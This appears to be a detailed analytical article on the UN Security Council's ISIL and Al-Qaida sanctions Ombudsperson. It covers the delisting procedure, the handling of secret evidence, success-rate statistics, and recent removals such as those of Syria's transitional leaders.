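| Information gathering | 2 months, plus up to 2 more | 4 months, plus up to 2 more |
| Dialogue and drafting of the report | 2 months, plus up to 2 more | 2 months, plus up to 2 more; the Ombudsperson may also shorten it |
| Committee's consideration | On the agenda after 30 days; 2 months in all for discussion and decision | On the agenda after 15 days with the report in all official languages; complete within 30 days of submission |
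| Effect of a recommendation to delist | None, because the Ombudsperson could not make one | Sanctions end 60 days after the Committee completes its consideration, unless members stop it |
| Letter to the petitioner after a refusal | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |

Recent cases have met the 2011 time limits for the first two stages only by using every extension. Malanjum's 2024 report gives dates for six cases, and information gathering took exactly six months in all of them. In the three cases where he had submitted his case report, he did so ten months after the case began, the longest the 2011 rules allow. The extensions were meant for cases that needed more time, but they seem to have become routine.

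**Acceptance.** A listed person or organisation can petition directly or through a lawyer. A dead person's estate can also petition, but a government cannot. The Ombudsperson returns any petition that does not address the criteria for listing, such as financing Al-Qaida or recruiting for it, and any repeat petition that contains nothing new. Petitioners do not need a lawyer, but they had one in 64 of the 111 cases the office had accepted by September 2024. The petitioner's name stays confidential during the review unless the petitioner wants it known.

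In the information-gathering stage, the Ombudsperson sends the petition to the Committee, the designating States, the petitioner's States of residence and nationality, and any other government that might have relevant information. Each of them can send information, give an opinion on the request and suggest questions for the petitioner. The Monitoring Team contributes court decisions, news reports and its own assessment of the petitioner's factual claims. Governments with an arrangement for sharing classified material may also show it to the Ombudsperson. At the end of this stage, the Ombudsperson tells the Committee which States have supplied information.

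Nobody has to answer, however. In the two cases the Committee decided between April and September 2024, seven States did not reply. During those months, some designating States sent detailed information, and others stated only a position. Malanjum described the Monitoring Team's contributions to the four cases then open as "not extensive". He argued that once a petitioner has offered an explanation, governments that want to keep the listing should provide more than the published narrative summary, or at least explain why it is still valid.

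**Dialogue.** The Ombudsperson puts the questions to the petitioner and passes the answers back to the governments, the Committee and the Monitoring Team. The answers may lead to further questions. Under the 2011 rules, the Ombudsperson also asks the petitioner to sign a statement denying any current association with Al-Qaida and promising not to associate with it in future.

The Ombudsperson and the petitioner should meet if they can, and the Ombudsperson often travels to the petitioner's country to do so. In 2024 Malanjum made two such trips, interviewing one petitioner in person and, in the other case, the petitioner's lawyer. He considers a face-to-face interview critical for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. The Security Council sets deadlines for the review but does not guarantee money for these trips, and Malanjum warned that the UN's shortage of cash was making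 them hard to plan.

The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report, with help from the Monitoring Team. It summarises the information, describes the dialogue, analyses the arguments and ends with a recommendation. The test is whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. The Ombudsperson does not formally review the Committee's original decision to list the petitioner. However, the Ombudsperson may still conclude that the information now available does not show that the petitioner ever had a link to Al-Qaida. This matters to people like Abdelrazik, who denied ever meeting the listing criteria.

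**Presentation.** The Ombudsperson presents the report to the Committee in person and answers members' questions. Malanjum has asked members who find the report unclear to contact him before the meeting, preferably with written questions. He will not tell any government which way he is leaning until he has submitted the report.

### When the Ombudsperson recommends delisting

If the members do nothing, the sanctions end 60 days after the Committee finishes considering the report, so the petitioner doesn't need any votes.

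The Committee can stop the removal only by consensus. A designating State that still wants the person listed has to persuade all 14 other members within the 60 days. Before 2011, that State could keep the name on the list by objecting.

Any member that cannot get consensus, including one of the ten elected members, can ask the Committee's chair to submit the question to the Security Council. The Council then has a further 60 days to decide, and the sanctions stay in force in the meantime.

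The Security Council has the same 15 members as the Committee but different voting rules. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If the United States wanted to keep a name on the list and the other 14 members wanted to remove it, the United States could not block the delisting alone in the Committee, but it could refer the case to the Council and veto any draft resolution to delist. If an elected member such as Denmark were the only one opposed, it could also force a referral but would have no veto. It would need six other members to vote no or abstain to keep the draft below nine votes.

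The outcome would depend largely on whether the Council voted on a draft to remove the name or a draft to keep it. A draft to keep it would also need nine votes, and a permanent member that favoured delisting could veto it. The 2011 resolution describes the question as "whether to de-list", which suggests a vote on removal. A permanent member that wants to keep the sanctions could veto that.

The resolution is less clear about what happens if no draft passes. The Council is supposed to decide within 60 days, and the sanctions remain in force "for that period" and "until the question is decided by the Security Council". A petitioner's lawyer could argue from the first phrase that the sanctions lapse after 60 days, and a government could argue from the second that they continue until the Council decides. The government probably has the better argument if the Council voted on delisting and a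 veto defeated it, since that looks like a decision. If the Council never votes, the answer is much harder to predict.

Under reverse consensus, the permanent members can still keep a name on the list, but this power is harder to use. A member could once block a delisting in a closed committee without giving reasons. Now it must argue against an independent reviewer's report and take the dispute to the Security Council, where votes on resolutions are normally public. An elected member lost more, because it can no longer block a recommended delisting on its own at any stage.

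According to the Office of the Ombudsperson, the Committee had never overturned a recommendation as of May 2024. This is encouraging for petitioners, but it does not show that a permanent member would accept the delisting of someone it considered a serious danger. Such a case may not have arisen, since an Ombudsperson who had seen strong evidence of danger would presumably recommend keeping the name on the list.

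### When the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name on the list, the sanctions continue and the Committee does not need to vote. A member that disagrees can submit its own delisting request, but the Committee decides that request under the ordinary consensus rule, so one objection defeats it. A petitioner who fails to convince the Ombudsperson is therefore in much the same position as petitioners were before 2009.

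If the designating State itself requests the removal, reverse consensus applies whatever the Ombudsperson has recommended. The Committee also reviews names it has not examined for three years or more, although the 2011 rules appear to count a petition as a review, which would postpone the next one.

The petitioner cannot appeal the recommendation or the Committee's decision. They can petition again, but the Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners* states that the new petition must contain relevant additional information. The refusal letter may suggest what the petitioner could do or provide next time.

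Malanjum has described two obstacles to these repeat petitions. First, the Committee does not always revise the narrative summary after it refuses a request, even if the Ombudsperson's report has shown that parts of the summary are wrong or out of date, so the petitioner may have to answer the old accusations again. Second, the permanent members can read the earlier reports on the same person, but elected members and the petitioner's own government may not have access to them. Malanjum has asked the Committee to update the summaries based on his findings and to let him share the earlier reports while he gathers information.

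### The case of Yassine Chekkouri

The Ombudsperson, Malanjum, sent Yassine Chekkouri's petition to the Committee on 23 June 2023 as case 107. Information gathering ended on 23 December, and Malanjum submitted his comprehensive report on 23 April 2024. Both stages took the maximum time allowed under the 2011 limits, including full extensions.

Malanjum presented the report on 21 June, 59 days after he submitted it. Under the 2011 rules, the Committee had 30 days to finish considering a report. Translation may explain some of the delay, because those rules also required members to have the report in all the UN's official languages for 15 days before it went on the agenda. Malanjum said in the same year as his presentation that the UN's cash shortage was slowing the translation of long texts.

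On 23 August 2024, the Committee removed Chekkouri's name, and the asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo no longer applied to him (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2024). If the Committee finished considering the case on the day of the presentation, the 60 days ran out on 20 August, three days before the removal. These dates are consistent with the sanctions expiring because no member tried to stop the delisting. But the Committee deliberates in private, and its members may instead have agreed to the removal. They do not always use all the time they have. In a case that ended in 2013, the Committee delisted the petitioner after receiving the Ombudsperson's report but before the Ombudsperson had presented it.

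Chekkouri received formal notification and a redacted copy of the report on 6 September, more than 14 months after his petition reached the Committee. The report is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the original evidence against him was or why Malanjum found it insufficient. Malanjum has suggested publishing redacted reports in cases that end in delisting, although he recognised that governments might then share less information with him.

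Case 106 began four weeks before Chekkouri's but had the opposite outcome. Malanjum submitted the report on 26 March 2024 and presented it on 5 July, and the Committee decided that day to keep the petitioner on the list. The petitioner received a redacted report on 18 July. Because the request failed, the UN has not published the petitioner's name.

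## How secret evidence is reviewed

A review may involve information that the petitioner and some Committee members never see. The Ombudsperson reads it, judges how credible it is, and tells the petitioner as much as the government that supplied it will allow. Governments do not have to supply anything, so the result depends partly on what they choose to share and on what the Ombudsperson concludes when they share nothing.

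### Access arrangements

Few governments would give a UN official their intelligence without knowing who would read it and where the official would keep it. An access arrangement settles this in advance, along with how the comprehensive report may refer to the material. Malanjum has urged governments to sign one before they are involved in a case, because the deadlines leave little time to negotiate once a review begins.

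The terms can be strict. Under an agreement with Romania that the United Nations (2017) registered as a treaty, documents travel on paper through Romania's mission in New York. Only the Ombudsperson may read them, which seems to rule out even the office's legal officer. The Ombudsperson must lock them in a combination safe and may not remove them from the office or store or process them electronically. Translators need Romania's authorisation. The Ombudsperson may not pass anything to a third party without Romania's written consent, and this protection continues if either side ends the agreement.

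Catherine Marchi-Uhel, a former international judge, was Ombudsperson from 2015 to 2017. She described similar limits in a talk that the UN published, *From adjudicating international crimes to reviewing delisting requests by individuals and entities* (2016). She could receive classified information that she was not free to share with the petitioner, the petitioner's lawyer or even the Committee.

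The office had 22 agreements or arrangements and one ad hoc understanding in March 2025, according to *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025). The total had not changed in a year, although Malanjum had sent a model agreement to several governments, three of them in South-East Asia.

The United Nations' public list, *Arrangements/Agreements for Access to Confidential/Classified/Sensitive Information*, names 21 of the 22 states with such arrangements. Fifteen are European, and the others are Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Iraq, New Zealand and the United States. The ad hoc arrangement is with Syria. Of the Security Council's permanent members, Britain, France and the United States are on the list, but China and Russia are not. Sweden and Norway are also missing, although both belonged to the group of governments that campaigned for reform.

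The United States proposed most of the early names on the 1267 list. *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2023), a study based partly on interviews with diplomats and former Ombudspersons, reports that US lawyers also drafted most of the Ombudsperson's procedure. But the United States did not sign an access arrangement until 13 November 2015. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, had left office that July, so she served a full five years without a standing arrangement with the most important designating State. The UN does not publish every offer to share material case by case, so the United States may have shown her some.

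An arrangement with the designating State may also be of little use if the evidence came from elsewhere. *Between Law and the Exception* (Sullivan and de Goede, 2013) cites a leaked American embassy cable about people Italy had proposed for the list on behalf of the United States. Italy knew little about many of them and expected to have trouble justifying the listings unless the United States supplied the background. Italy signed an arrangement in 2020, but it can share only the evidence it holds.

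### The reasonable and credible basis test

The Security Council did not tell Prost how strong the case for a listing had to be, so she devised her own test ("I made it up!", she said later). Her successors have kept it. Under the office's published note on its approach, the information must give the listing a "reasonable and credible basis". Suspicion alone or an unsupported allegation is not enough.

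Marchi-Uhel and, later, Malanjum (2022), in *Open Briefing to Member States*, said that the Ombudsperson's test is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the Council imposes sanctions to prevent terrorism rather than punish it. Marchi-Uhel added that the information must still have enough substance to justify such severe restrictions.

Neither of them compared the test with the civil standard, which in countries such as Britain and Canada requires a claim to be more likely true than false. The Ombudsperson's test is probably lower than this too. Suppose a credible intelligence summary describes a petitioner sending money to an Al-Qaida cell last year, and the petitioner gives an equally credible innocent explanation. A civil court would reject the government's claim because the government had not shown that it was more likely true than false. An Ombudsperson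 could presumably accept that the explanation might be true and still find a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.

The burden of proof is also unclear. Lang notes that petitioners are not presumed innocent and that the Ombudsperson may hold a refusal to answer questions against them. But Malanjum expects governments that want to keep the listing to answer the petitioner's explanation. So in practice the petitioner has to speak first, and a government that doesn't respond risks losing the case.

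Gavin Sullivan, a legal scholar who interviewed Prost in 2012, has been one of the test's main critics. He has also represented listed people, including Naif al-Qaysi, a former Yemeni governor whom the Security Council listed in 2017, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Dr Gavin Sullivan's pro bono work featured in New York Review* (2026). He therefore has a stake in the argument, but also direct experience of a confidential procedure that few other scholars have. Sullivan and de Goede argue that the test relies more on inference and speculation than ordinary standards of proof do, and that it strengthens sanctions as a way to act against people before they have done anything.

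Prost did have governments in mind when she chose the test. Lang reports that she told Sullivan she wanted one that was "realistic and practical" for the States responsible for many of the listings. If she had refused to consider intelligence at all, those States might have stopped supporting the office. But the criticism applies more to the wording of the test than to the outcomes of reviews, since most completed reviews have ended in delisting.

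### Why the question is about the present

The Ombudsperson judges only whether a listing is justified today, and Malanjum makes no assumptions about what the Committee knew when it made the listing.

The Ombudsperson assesses whether a listing is justified now, rather than hearing an appeal against the original decision, for two reasons. In principle, sanctions meant to prevent a threat need a current threat to justify them, and a person who left Al-Qaida ten years ago no longer poses one. In practice, Committee members often discussed intelligence in private before a listing and did not put it before the whole Committee, so there would have been no proper record to examine on appeal.

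The main reason the Ombudsperson does not review the original listing decisions may have been political. Prost told Sullivan that she would not have lasted long in the job if she had started reviewing them. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, the third Ombudsperson, told Lang that, given how the Committee makes listings, any judicial review of them would end in their repeal. Under the present test, a designating State can lose a case without anyone finding that it was wrong to propose the name.

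This approach can help petitioners because they can bring new evidence, and a government cannot simply defend an old decision. Some governments have told the Ombudsperson that they have no updated information and that the grounds for the listing therefore remain. Lang thinks this misses the point, because a government that cannot justify a listing now should lose. However, older information evidently still counts for something. Marchi-Uhel published guidance on how petitioners can show that they have broken with Al-Qaida, which they would not need to do if old evidence no longer counted.

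Petitioners whom the Committee should never have listed can get off the list, but they receive no finding that the listing was wrongful and no compensation. Sullivan and de Goede describe a "temporal chasm" between the original decision and the review, which they say makes it easier to justify the use of intelligence. Sullivan developed his critique in a later book, which includes a chapter on the office, *The List As Multiple Object* (2020). According to Lang, Sullivan argues in the book that the approach accommodates the powerful States and lends legitimacy to an illegitimate system. Lang replies that the Council would never have accepted a review of its original decisions. That is probably true, but it doesn't help a person who was wrongly listed and wants that acknowledged.

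### Assertions, judgments and torture

Prost decided early on to ignore an allegation unless the government provided the information supporting it. Some governments were surprised that they could not keep a name on the list just by assuring her that they had evidence against the person.

The information States provide instead is often still thin. Marchi-Uhel said that they usually sent summaries of a petitioner's activities and that she rarely learned the source. A summary with dates, amounts and names satisfies Prost's rule, and the Ombudsperson can compare it with other information. But she usually cannot find out whether the details came from an intercepted call, a paid informant or a rival of the petitioner.

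The Ombudsperson's office does some investigating of its own by searching public sources and social networks, meeting officials and sometimes interviewing witnesses. Kipfer Fasciati told Lang that the Monitoring Team could usually add only the official file on the listing.

Some listings rest on the judgment of a national court. Malanjum treats a judgment as relevant but does not consider himself bound by the court's findings or inferences. He looks at the information behind the judgment, the petitioner's explanations and anything else he has gathered. The court may have been answering a different question, such as whether someone committed a particular crime in 2008. A conviction therefore does not guarantee that the listing will continue, nor does an acquittal guarantee removal, because the Ombudsperson's test is lower than the criminal one.

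Torture is a harder problem because the Ombudsperson often does not know how information was obtained. The narrative summary on Abdelrazik, the Canadian whose government had prevented him from returning home, alleged that he was close to Abu Zubaydah, a suspected Al-Qaida operative. Sullivan and de Goede note that the United States admitted waterboarding Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002. They concluded in 2013 that the Ombudsperson's standards did not appear to exclude information obtained through torture in principle.

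Marchi-Uhel later stated the clearer rule that she would not rely on information if she was satisfied it had been obtained through torture. She also took seriously any claim that a State had planted evidence if the petitioner supported it with credible and specific material.

The effect of Marchi-Uhel's rule depends on how "satisfied" is interpreted. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, faced the same difficulty in 2005 in *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)*. All the judges agreed that courts must exclude evidence obtained by torture, but they disagreed about doubtful cases. The majority would exclude evidence only if it was more likely than not that torture had produced it, the minority if there was a real risk that it had. Marchi-Uhel's rule seems closer to the majority's. A petitioner who does not know what the information is or where it came from will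 find it very hard to show that it came from torture.

### What the petitioner is told

Before the review, a petitioner normally has only the published narrative summary. Since Marchi-Uhel's time, petitioners have also had a public guide to the office's reasoning, which explains, for example, what counts as association with Al-Qaida and how the Ombudsperson draws inferences.

The petitioner learns most during the dialogue stage. The interview lasts from several hours to two days, and the petitioner's lawyer usually attends. The Ombudsperson describes the incriminating information aloud but does not hand over the documents. She may have agreed the wording with the government that supplied the information. Prost told Sullivan and de Goede that governments sometimes gave her the only wording they would allow, and that she sometimes asked them, "I'm going to ask this question, is that okay?"

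The Ombudspersons believe that petitioners learn the essence of the case against them this way, but the petitioners' lawyers are less sure. One lawyer told Lang that the "dialogue" had really been an eight-hour interrogation based on material not disclosed to the petitioner's side. A petitioner may have to explain a telephone call from fifteen years ago without seeing the transcript.

The petitioner receives reasons after the Committee's decision. For years these came in a letter with a summary of the Ombudsperson's analysis, and some letters gave very little explanation. When the Committee removed one of Sullivan's clients after more than eight years on the list, the only reason it gave was that nothing in his circumstances suggested that anything except "a personal choice" was keeping him away from Al-Qaida.

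According to Malanjum's (2024) *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, the office and the Committee began sending petitioners a redacted copy of the comprehensive report instead in 2021. Resolution 2734 made this mandatory in June 2024, for refusals as well as delistings. The full reports are 20 to 50 pages long, according to Lang, so the difference can be substantial. The Committee is supposed to redact only what security requires, so the petitioner can now follow most of the reasoning.

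But the petitioner receives the report after the decision, too late to help with the original petition, though it can help with a second petition or a case in a national court. If the most important evidence was secret, the Committee has presumably removed it from the report.

### The proposal to publish reports

The public sees none of this review. In September 2024 a member State suggested that the UN publish the comprehensive report whenever a petitioner comes off the list. Malanjum supported publishing a redacted version, which would show how an Ombudsperson reasons without naming anyone still on the list. But he acknowledged that governments might share less if they knew their information could become public, and that the reports contain personal details that may need protection.

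The governments' concern is understandable, since the UN would publish reports only when the evidence for the listing was too weak. A designating State that shared information would know that the public might read about it if it failed to convince the Ombudsperson. Redacting the sources would not easily hide that the government had made a weak case.

Malanjum raised the idea with the Committee's chair in October 2024. The question was still open in March 2025. By then the Committee was waiting for a new chair, and Malanjum had given notice that he would resign effective 1 October 2025.

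### How many governments reply

Malanjum's reports give figures for three consecutive periods of roughly six months.

| Period | Requests sent to States | Submissions with information | States that never replied in completed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to March 2024 | 37 | 21 | 5, in one case |
| March to September 2024 | 5 | 17 | 7, in two cases |
| September 2024 to March 2025 | 5 | 5 | 1, in three cases |

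These numbers do not give a response rate, because some States sent several submissions and many submissions answered requests from an earlier period. The counts also do not show how useful the information was. In the middle period, which produced the 17 submissions, four States replied that they had nothing to share and five gave an opinion on the delisting. The drop from seven States that did not respond to one is encouraging, but it covers only five cases.

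It may not matter much if a State that once gave a petitioner a visa doesn't reply, but it matters more if the designating State doesn't. In March 2024, Malanjum complained that some designating States took a "hands-off" approach and often provided very little. A year later, he reported that two of the three designating States he had asked had sent detailed information.

Governments may not provide information because they are protecting a source, have nothing to share, or don't consider the case important enough to search their files. A lack of money can also keep the Ombudsperson from getting information, since some officials will discuss sensitive material only in person. The UN's cash shortage forced Malanjum to cancel a trip to meet one petitioner and the authorities in that country's capital. The Committee gave him two more months, and he eventually went.

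Malanjum does not hold missing information against the petitioner, and he says a gap can mean that no information exists to justify the listing. He also asks States for any information that helps the petitioner. This request is harder to enforce, because a government that wants to keep a listing can leave it out, and the Ombudsperson may never find out.

### Persuade the Ombudsperson or lose

Critics mainly object that petitioners cannot answer evidence that neither they nor their lawyers have seen. Defenders usually reply that governments must persuade an independent Ombudsperson, and that a government that withholds its evidence from the Ombudsperson will lose.

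The reply is somewhat persuasive, and Kadi's case may be an example. In March 2012 a US court upheld his separate American listing. According to Sullivan and de Goede, the court found it "amply supported" by public and secret evidence. Prost, who had seen less of that evidence, reviewed his UN listing, and the Committee removed him from the list in October 2012. *UN Sanctions, Human Rights and the Ombudsperson*, Chatham House's summary of a 2013 meeting with Prost, presents the American ruling as a contrasting approach.

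Sullivan and de Goede take the difference as a sign that political motives influence the Committee. That is possible, but the two reviews also differed in their questions and evidence. If Washington did withhold its best evidence, it lost in the way predicted in the reply. For governments, this is a drawback of secrecy, because a person could come off the list even though good evidence against them exists.

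The Ombudsperson's review protects petitioners much less when a government shares evidence that is wrong. Intelligence agencies later dropped sources for much of the reporting on Al Barakaat because they suspected fabrication. A fabricated report can be detailed and consistent, and an Ombudsperson who reads only a summary of it may well be persuaded. The petitioner might be able to prove that a meeting never took place, but only after learning when and where it supposedly happened. The Ombudsperson can notice that a case is vague or contradicts itself, but is much less likely to notice a convincing mistake about the petitioner's life.

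It is hard to establish how often this happens. Marchi-Uhel agreed that relying on decisive classified information without disclosing it could raise serious concerns about fairness, but said in 2016 that this had not yet happened. If so, it did not happen in any of the 59 reviews the office completed in its first six years. But the arrangement with the United States was then only about six months old, so the office had had little time to receive the kind of evidence most likely to raise these concerns.

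Lang considers the procedure flawed but thinks the high rate of delisting recommendations suggests that petitioners get a fair hearing. The rate is some reassurance that Ombudspersons do not simply defer to governments. It is less reassuring about the petitioners who lost, since they are the ones undisclosed evidence might have harmed.

### Special advocates and closed hearings

National courts have another way of handling secret evidence. In Britain, Part 2 of the Justice and Security Act 2013 allows a civil court to hold a closed hearing without one of the parties or that party's own lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, attends instead, reads the secret material and argues for the excluded party. The UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* devotes about seventy pages to concerns about this procedure.

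A petitioner before the Ombudsperson has no special advocate. The Ombudsperson gathers the evidence, questions the petitioner, looks for weaknesses in the government's case and then judges it. A conscientious Ombudsperson will try to think of the objections a defence lawyer would raise, but raising them is a special advocate's only job. A British judge also has more power over the government than the Ombudsperson does. If the government refuses to disclose or summarise material as the court requires, the judge can stop it from relying on that material or order it to concede a point.

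The Ombudsperson has one advantage over special advocates, who generally cannot discuss the case with the person they are helping once they have read the secret material, unless the court allows it. The Ombudsperson interviews the petitioner after reading the governments' information, and so can ask about a particular trip or payment, within the limits those governments have set. The Ombudsperson can also collect intelligence from several countries, while a national court mostly depends on what its own government has and is free to show.

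The Security Council could answer part of the objection by adding a special advocate to the procedure. But if other access arrangements resemble Romania's, which lets only the Ombudsperson read the documents, the UN would have to renegotiate them one by one. Some governments that trusted one UN official might not trust a second reader whose job was to argue against them.

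## Delisting results with and without an Ombudsperson

Most people who petition the Ombudsperson come off the list. Malanjum reported that by 28 March 2025 the Committee had decided 105 petitions after a full review and granted 72 of them. The UN Security Council then announced that another petitioner had come off on 9 June. This was almost certainly the one case that had been awaiting a decision in March, because the only other open review had barely begun. That makes 73 petitions granted and 33 refused, a success rate of 69 per cent.

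Petitions succeeded much more often in the office's early years. Since mid-2016, only slightly more than half have succeeded. People also come off the 1267 list by other routes, and the UN keeps several sanctions lists that the Ombudsperson has no power to review. Comparing results across these routes and lists gives some idea of how much difference the office makes, although the people and politics differ in each case.

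### What the totals count

The 72 petitions granted by March 2025 removed 67 people and 28 organisations. Only eight of the petitions the office has accepted involved an organisation, so a few successful petitions account for all 28. All 28 organisations had been removed by July 2016 (United Nations, 2016). Every petition granted since then has removed one person.

The success rate leaves out four people whom the Committee delisted before the Ombudsperson's process was complete. Counting them as successes would raise the rate by about one percentage point.

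In practice, the Ombudsperson's recommendation has decided the result. The Committee had never overturned one by May 2024, and Malanjum's next two reports describe five more decisions, all in line with his recommendations. For each of the three refusals between July 2024 and March 2025, the Committee decided on the day he presented his report. He presented his report on Lionel Dumont on 23 December 2024, and the delisting followed on 21 February 2025, exactly 60 days later, which is what reverse consensus would produce if no member acted.

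An Ombudsperson could keep this record by recommending only what the Committee was likely to accept. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot rule this out. Kadi's case is some evidence against it, because the UN removed him from its list in 2012 while he was still on the US list. Either way, the success rate since 2011 mainly reflects the recommendations of four Ombudspersons and the evidence governments gave them, rather than votes in the Committee.

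The rate also covers only those who chose to apply. An active ISIL commander is unlikely to sit for an interview, while someone with a good explanation and a lawyer has a strong reason to apply. The rate therefore does not show that seven in ten of all the names on the list lack a sufficient basis.

### Why refusals became more common

The office reports to the Security Council every six months. The running totals show how the results changed.

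| Up to | Decided | Granted | Refused | Granted since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 62 | 50 | 12 | 50 of 62 |
| August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 7 of 12 |
| December 2021 | 88 | 65 | 23 | 8 of 14 |
| March 2024 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 5 of 12 |
| June 2025 | 106 | 73 | 33 | 3 of 6 |

Up to July 2016, four in five petitions succeeded. After that, the Committee granted 23 and refused 21. If every petitioner had faced the same odds, a gap this large between the two periods would arise by chance only a few times in a thousand.

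The change may have begun slightly earlier. In the six months to January 2016, four people came off the list through the Ombudsperson and three were refused (United Nations, 2016). Those three made up a quarter of all refusals up to July 2016.

One explanation is that people with the weakest cases against them petitioned first. Those whom the Committee had listed on little evidence after September 2001 had good reason to petition as soon as the office opened. Later petitioners were more likely to face a stronger case, or to have been listed after the Council began to require detailed statements of case. The success rate would then fall even if every Ombudsperson reviewed petitions in the same way.

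This is probably the largest part of the answer, but outsiders can't test it properly. The obvious test is to compare when the Committee listed the successful petitioners with when it listed the unsuccessful ones, but the UN publishes the names only of people who come off the list. This protects the petitioners but also hides when the refused ones were listed. The office could publish the years of those listings without names, though on such a small list a year might identify some people. Malanjum reported in March 2025 that his staff had been analysing statistics collected since the office began, with later research in mind, so a better answer may appear.

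ISIL cases are a less convincing explanation for the start of the decline. The Council added ISIL to the list's name in December 2015. Reviews take most of a year, so the petitions that failed in the half-year to January 2016 must have begun before the name changed. Some ISIL members were already on the list because of the group's earlier links to Al-Qaida, but there is no sign that many of them were petitioning. ISIL cases could explain more of the later refusals, because evidence about someone who joined the group in 2014 is more recent than evidence about a charity worker in 2001.

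The published totals do not separate first petitions from repeats. A person who lost once may lose again, which would lower the success rate, but some may win the second time with new information. Someone who failed in 2014 and succeeded in 2018 would presumably be counted once as a refusal and once as a delisting, so the 33 refusals may concern fewer than 33 people, some of whom may no longer be on the list.

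Later Ombudspersons may have been stricter than Prost, but the totals can't show whether they were, because she also had the oldest listings to review. She left in July 2015, just before the first half-year with nearly as many refusals as removals. Her successors kept her test, and their results differ little from one another. Between July 2016 and August 2018, when the decisions rested on Marchi-Uhel's reports, 7 of 12 petitions succeeded. From then until December 2021, mostly under Kipfer Fasciati, 8 of 14 did, followed by 8 of 18 up to June 2025, mostly under Malanjum. With so few cases, these differences could easily be chance, so the only clear contrast is between Prost and everyone after her.

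Better evidence from governments may also have contributed to the fall in the success rate. The United States signed its access arrangement in November 2015, too late for most of the cases decided by January 2016 but in time for nearly all the later ones. If American intelligence then persuaded Ombudspersons to keep some names on the list, governments would see the fall as an improvement, while petitioners might see it as the point when they began to lose because of secret evidence. Both views could be right, and the number of refusals does not show how good the evidence was.

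### Fewer people are applying

The office accepted 66 petitions between mid-2010 and January 2016, or about twelve a year. It had accepted another 33 by December 2021, or between five and six a year, bringing the total to 99 (United Nations, 2021). The total then took more than three years to reach 112. Malanjum sent case 111 to the Committee in February 2024 and case 112 in March 2025, with none in the 13 months between.

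The Ombudsperson's workload fell accordingly. Prost submitted 11 comprehensive reports in the six months to early 2014 (United Nations, 2014), while Malanjum submitted two between April and September 2024.

Vacancies also interrupted the work. According to the United Nations report for February 2018, the office submitted no reports in the six months after Marchi-Uhel left, although she returned to present two earlier ones. The total number of resolved cases was 77 that month and had not changed a year later (United Nations, 2019). The UN has since appointed Vera Ngassa, a Cameroonian judge, to succeed Malanjum.

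Malanjum found that many listed people, and even some of their governments, did not know about the procedure, and he partly blamed this for the shortage of petitions. He spent much of 2024 trying to publicise the procedure in South-East Asia, where he discussed with several governments how many of their nationals were on the list and how to tell them that they could apply. Over the following six months, the office accepted one new petition and sent back a repeat request that contained nothing new. Six months is too short a period to judge the campaign, but the response does not suggest that many people had failed to apply only because they did not know about the office.

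Many listed people have never applied. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) includes an entry numbered 433 for a man the Committee listed in January 2023, which suggests that it has listed at least 433 people. Individuals have filed or joined 106 petitions, some of them repeats, so at most about a quarter of the people listed can have used the procedure. Some of the others are dead, some are presumably still fighting, and others may be in places where applying is difficult. In one recent case, Malanjum could not contact the petitioner directly for security reasons, so he had to speak to a relative and a lawyer.

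Fewer petitions could therefore mean that the office has already dealt with most of the people who had a good case. It could also mean that people with good cases do not know about the office or cannot reach it. The statistics would be the same either way, so they don't show whether the office is succeeding or failing.

### Coming off the list without the Ombudsperson

The Committee can delist people on its own initiative or at a government's request, and the Security Council can remove a name by resolution. Between November 2025 and October 2026, governments used these routes to remove at least 13 entries without having to wait for a comprehensive report.

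**Reviews of old entries.** On 21 May 2026 the Committee removed seven people linked to Pakistan. Their entries described six as dead or reportedly dead. A drone strike had reportedly killed one of them, the Al-Qaida courier Hassan Ghul, in October 2012, less than seven months after the Committee listed him. The Committee reviewed his entry in November 2021 and kept it for another four and a half years. Mohammed Tufail, born in 1930, had stayed on the list through reviews in 2010, 2019 and 2022.

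The Committee may have wanted proof of death, or assurance that the dead men's money would not reach someone dangerous. But a procedure that takes more than 13 years to remove a man reported dead is poor protection for a living person who says the evidence is wrong. Reviewers also don't have to interview the person concerned.

**Removal for political reasons.** The Syrian cases show how quickly governments can act when they want to. Ahmed al-Sharaa had led Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian armed group with ties to Al-Qaida, and its successor, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. He became Syria's president after the Assad government fell in December 2024. He was still on the sanctions list, so he faced an asset freeze and a travel ban, which was awkward for governments that wanted to deal with him and help rebuild the country.

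In November 2025 the Security Council removed Syria's transitional president and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, from the sanctions list in resolution 2799. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2799 (2025), Removing Syria’s Transitional President, Interior Minister* (2025) records 14 votes in favour and an abstention by China. The United States, which sponsored the resolution, called it a "clear political signal". Several members said it would help Syria's economy recover. China objected that foreign terrorist fighters, including members of the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, remained in Syria, and that the United States had pushed the resolution through to serve its own interests.

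A Council resolution had a practical advantage over an ordinary request to the Committee, where China could have blocked the removal by objecting. China could also have vetoed the resolution, but abstaining allowed it to record its doubts without stopping the removal.

Al-Nusrah Front itself stayed on the list for several more months. According to Arab News' *In major policy shift on Syria, UN Security Council lifts sanctions* (2026), the Committee removed the group by consensus on 27 February 2026, at the new Syrian government's request. This also ended the sanctions on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which the UN had treated as another name for the group.

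Some of the group's lesser members had to wait longer. Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions news site, reproduces the UN announcement that three more people had been removed from the list on 24 October at the designating State's request. Two were regional commanders of Al-Nusrah Front. The third, Shafi al-Ajmi, was a Kuwaiti who had raised money for it. Kuwait had released him from prison under a pardon in November 2023, but the Committee reviewed his entry a year later and kept it.

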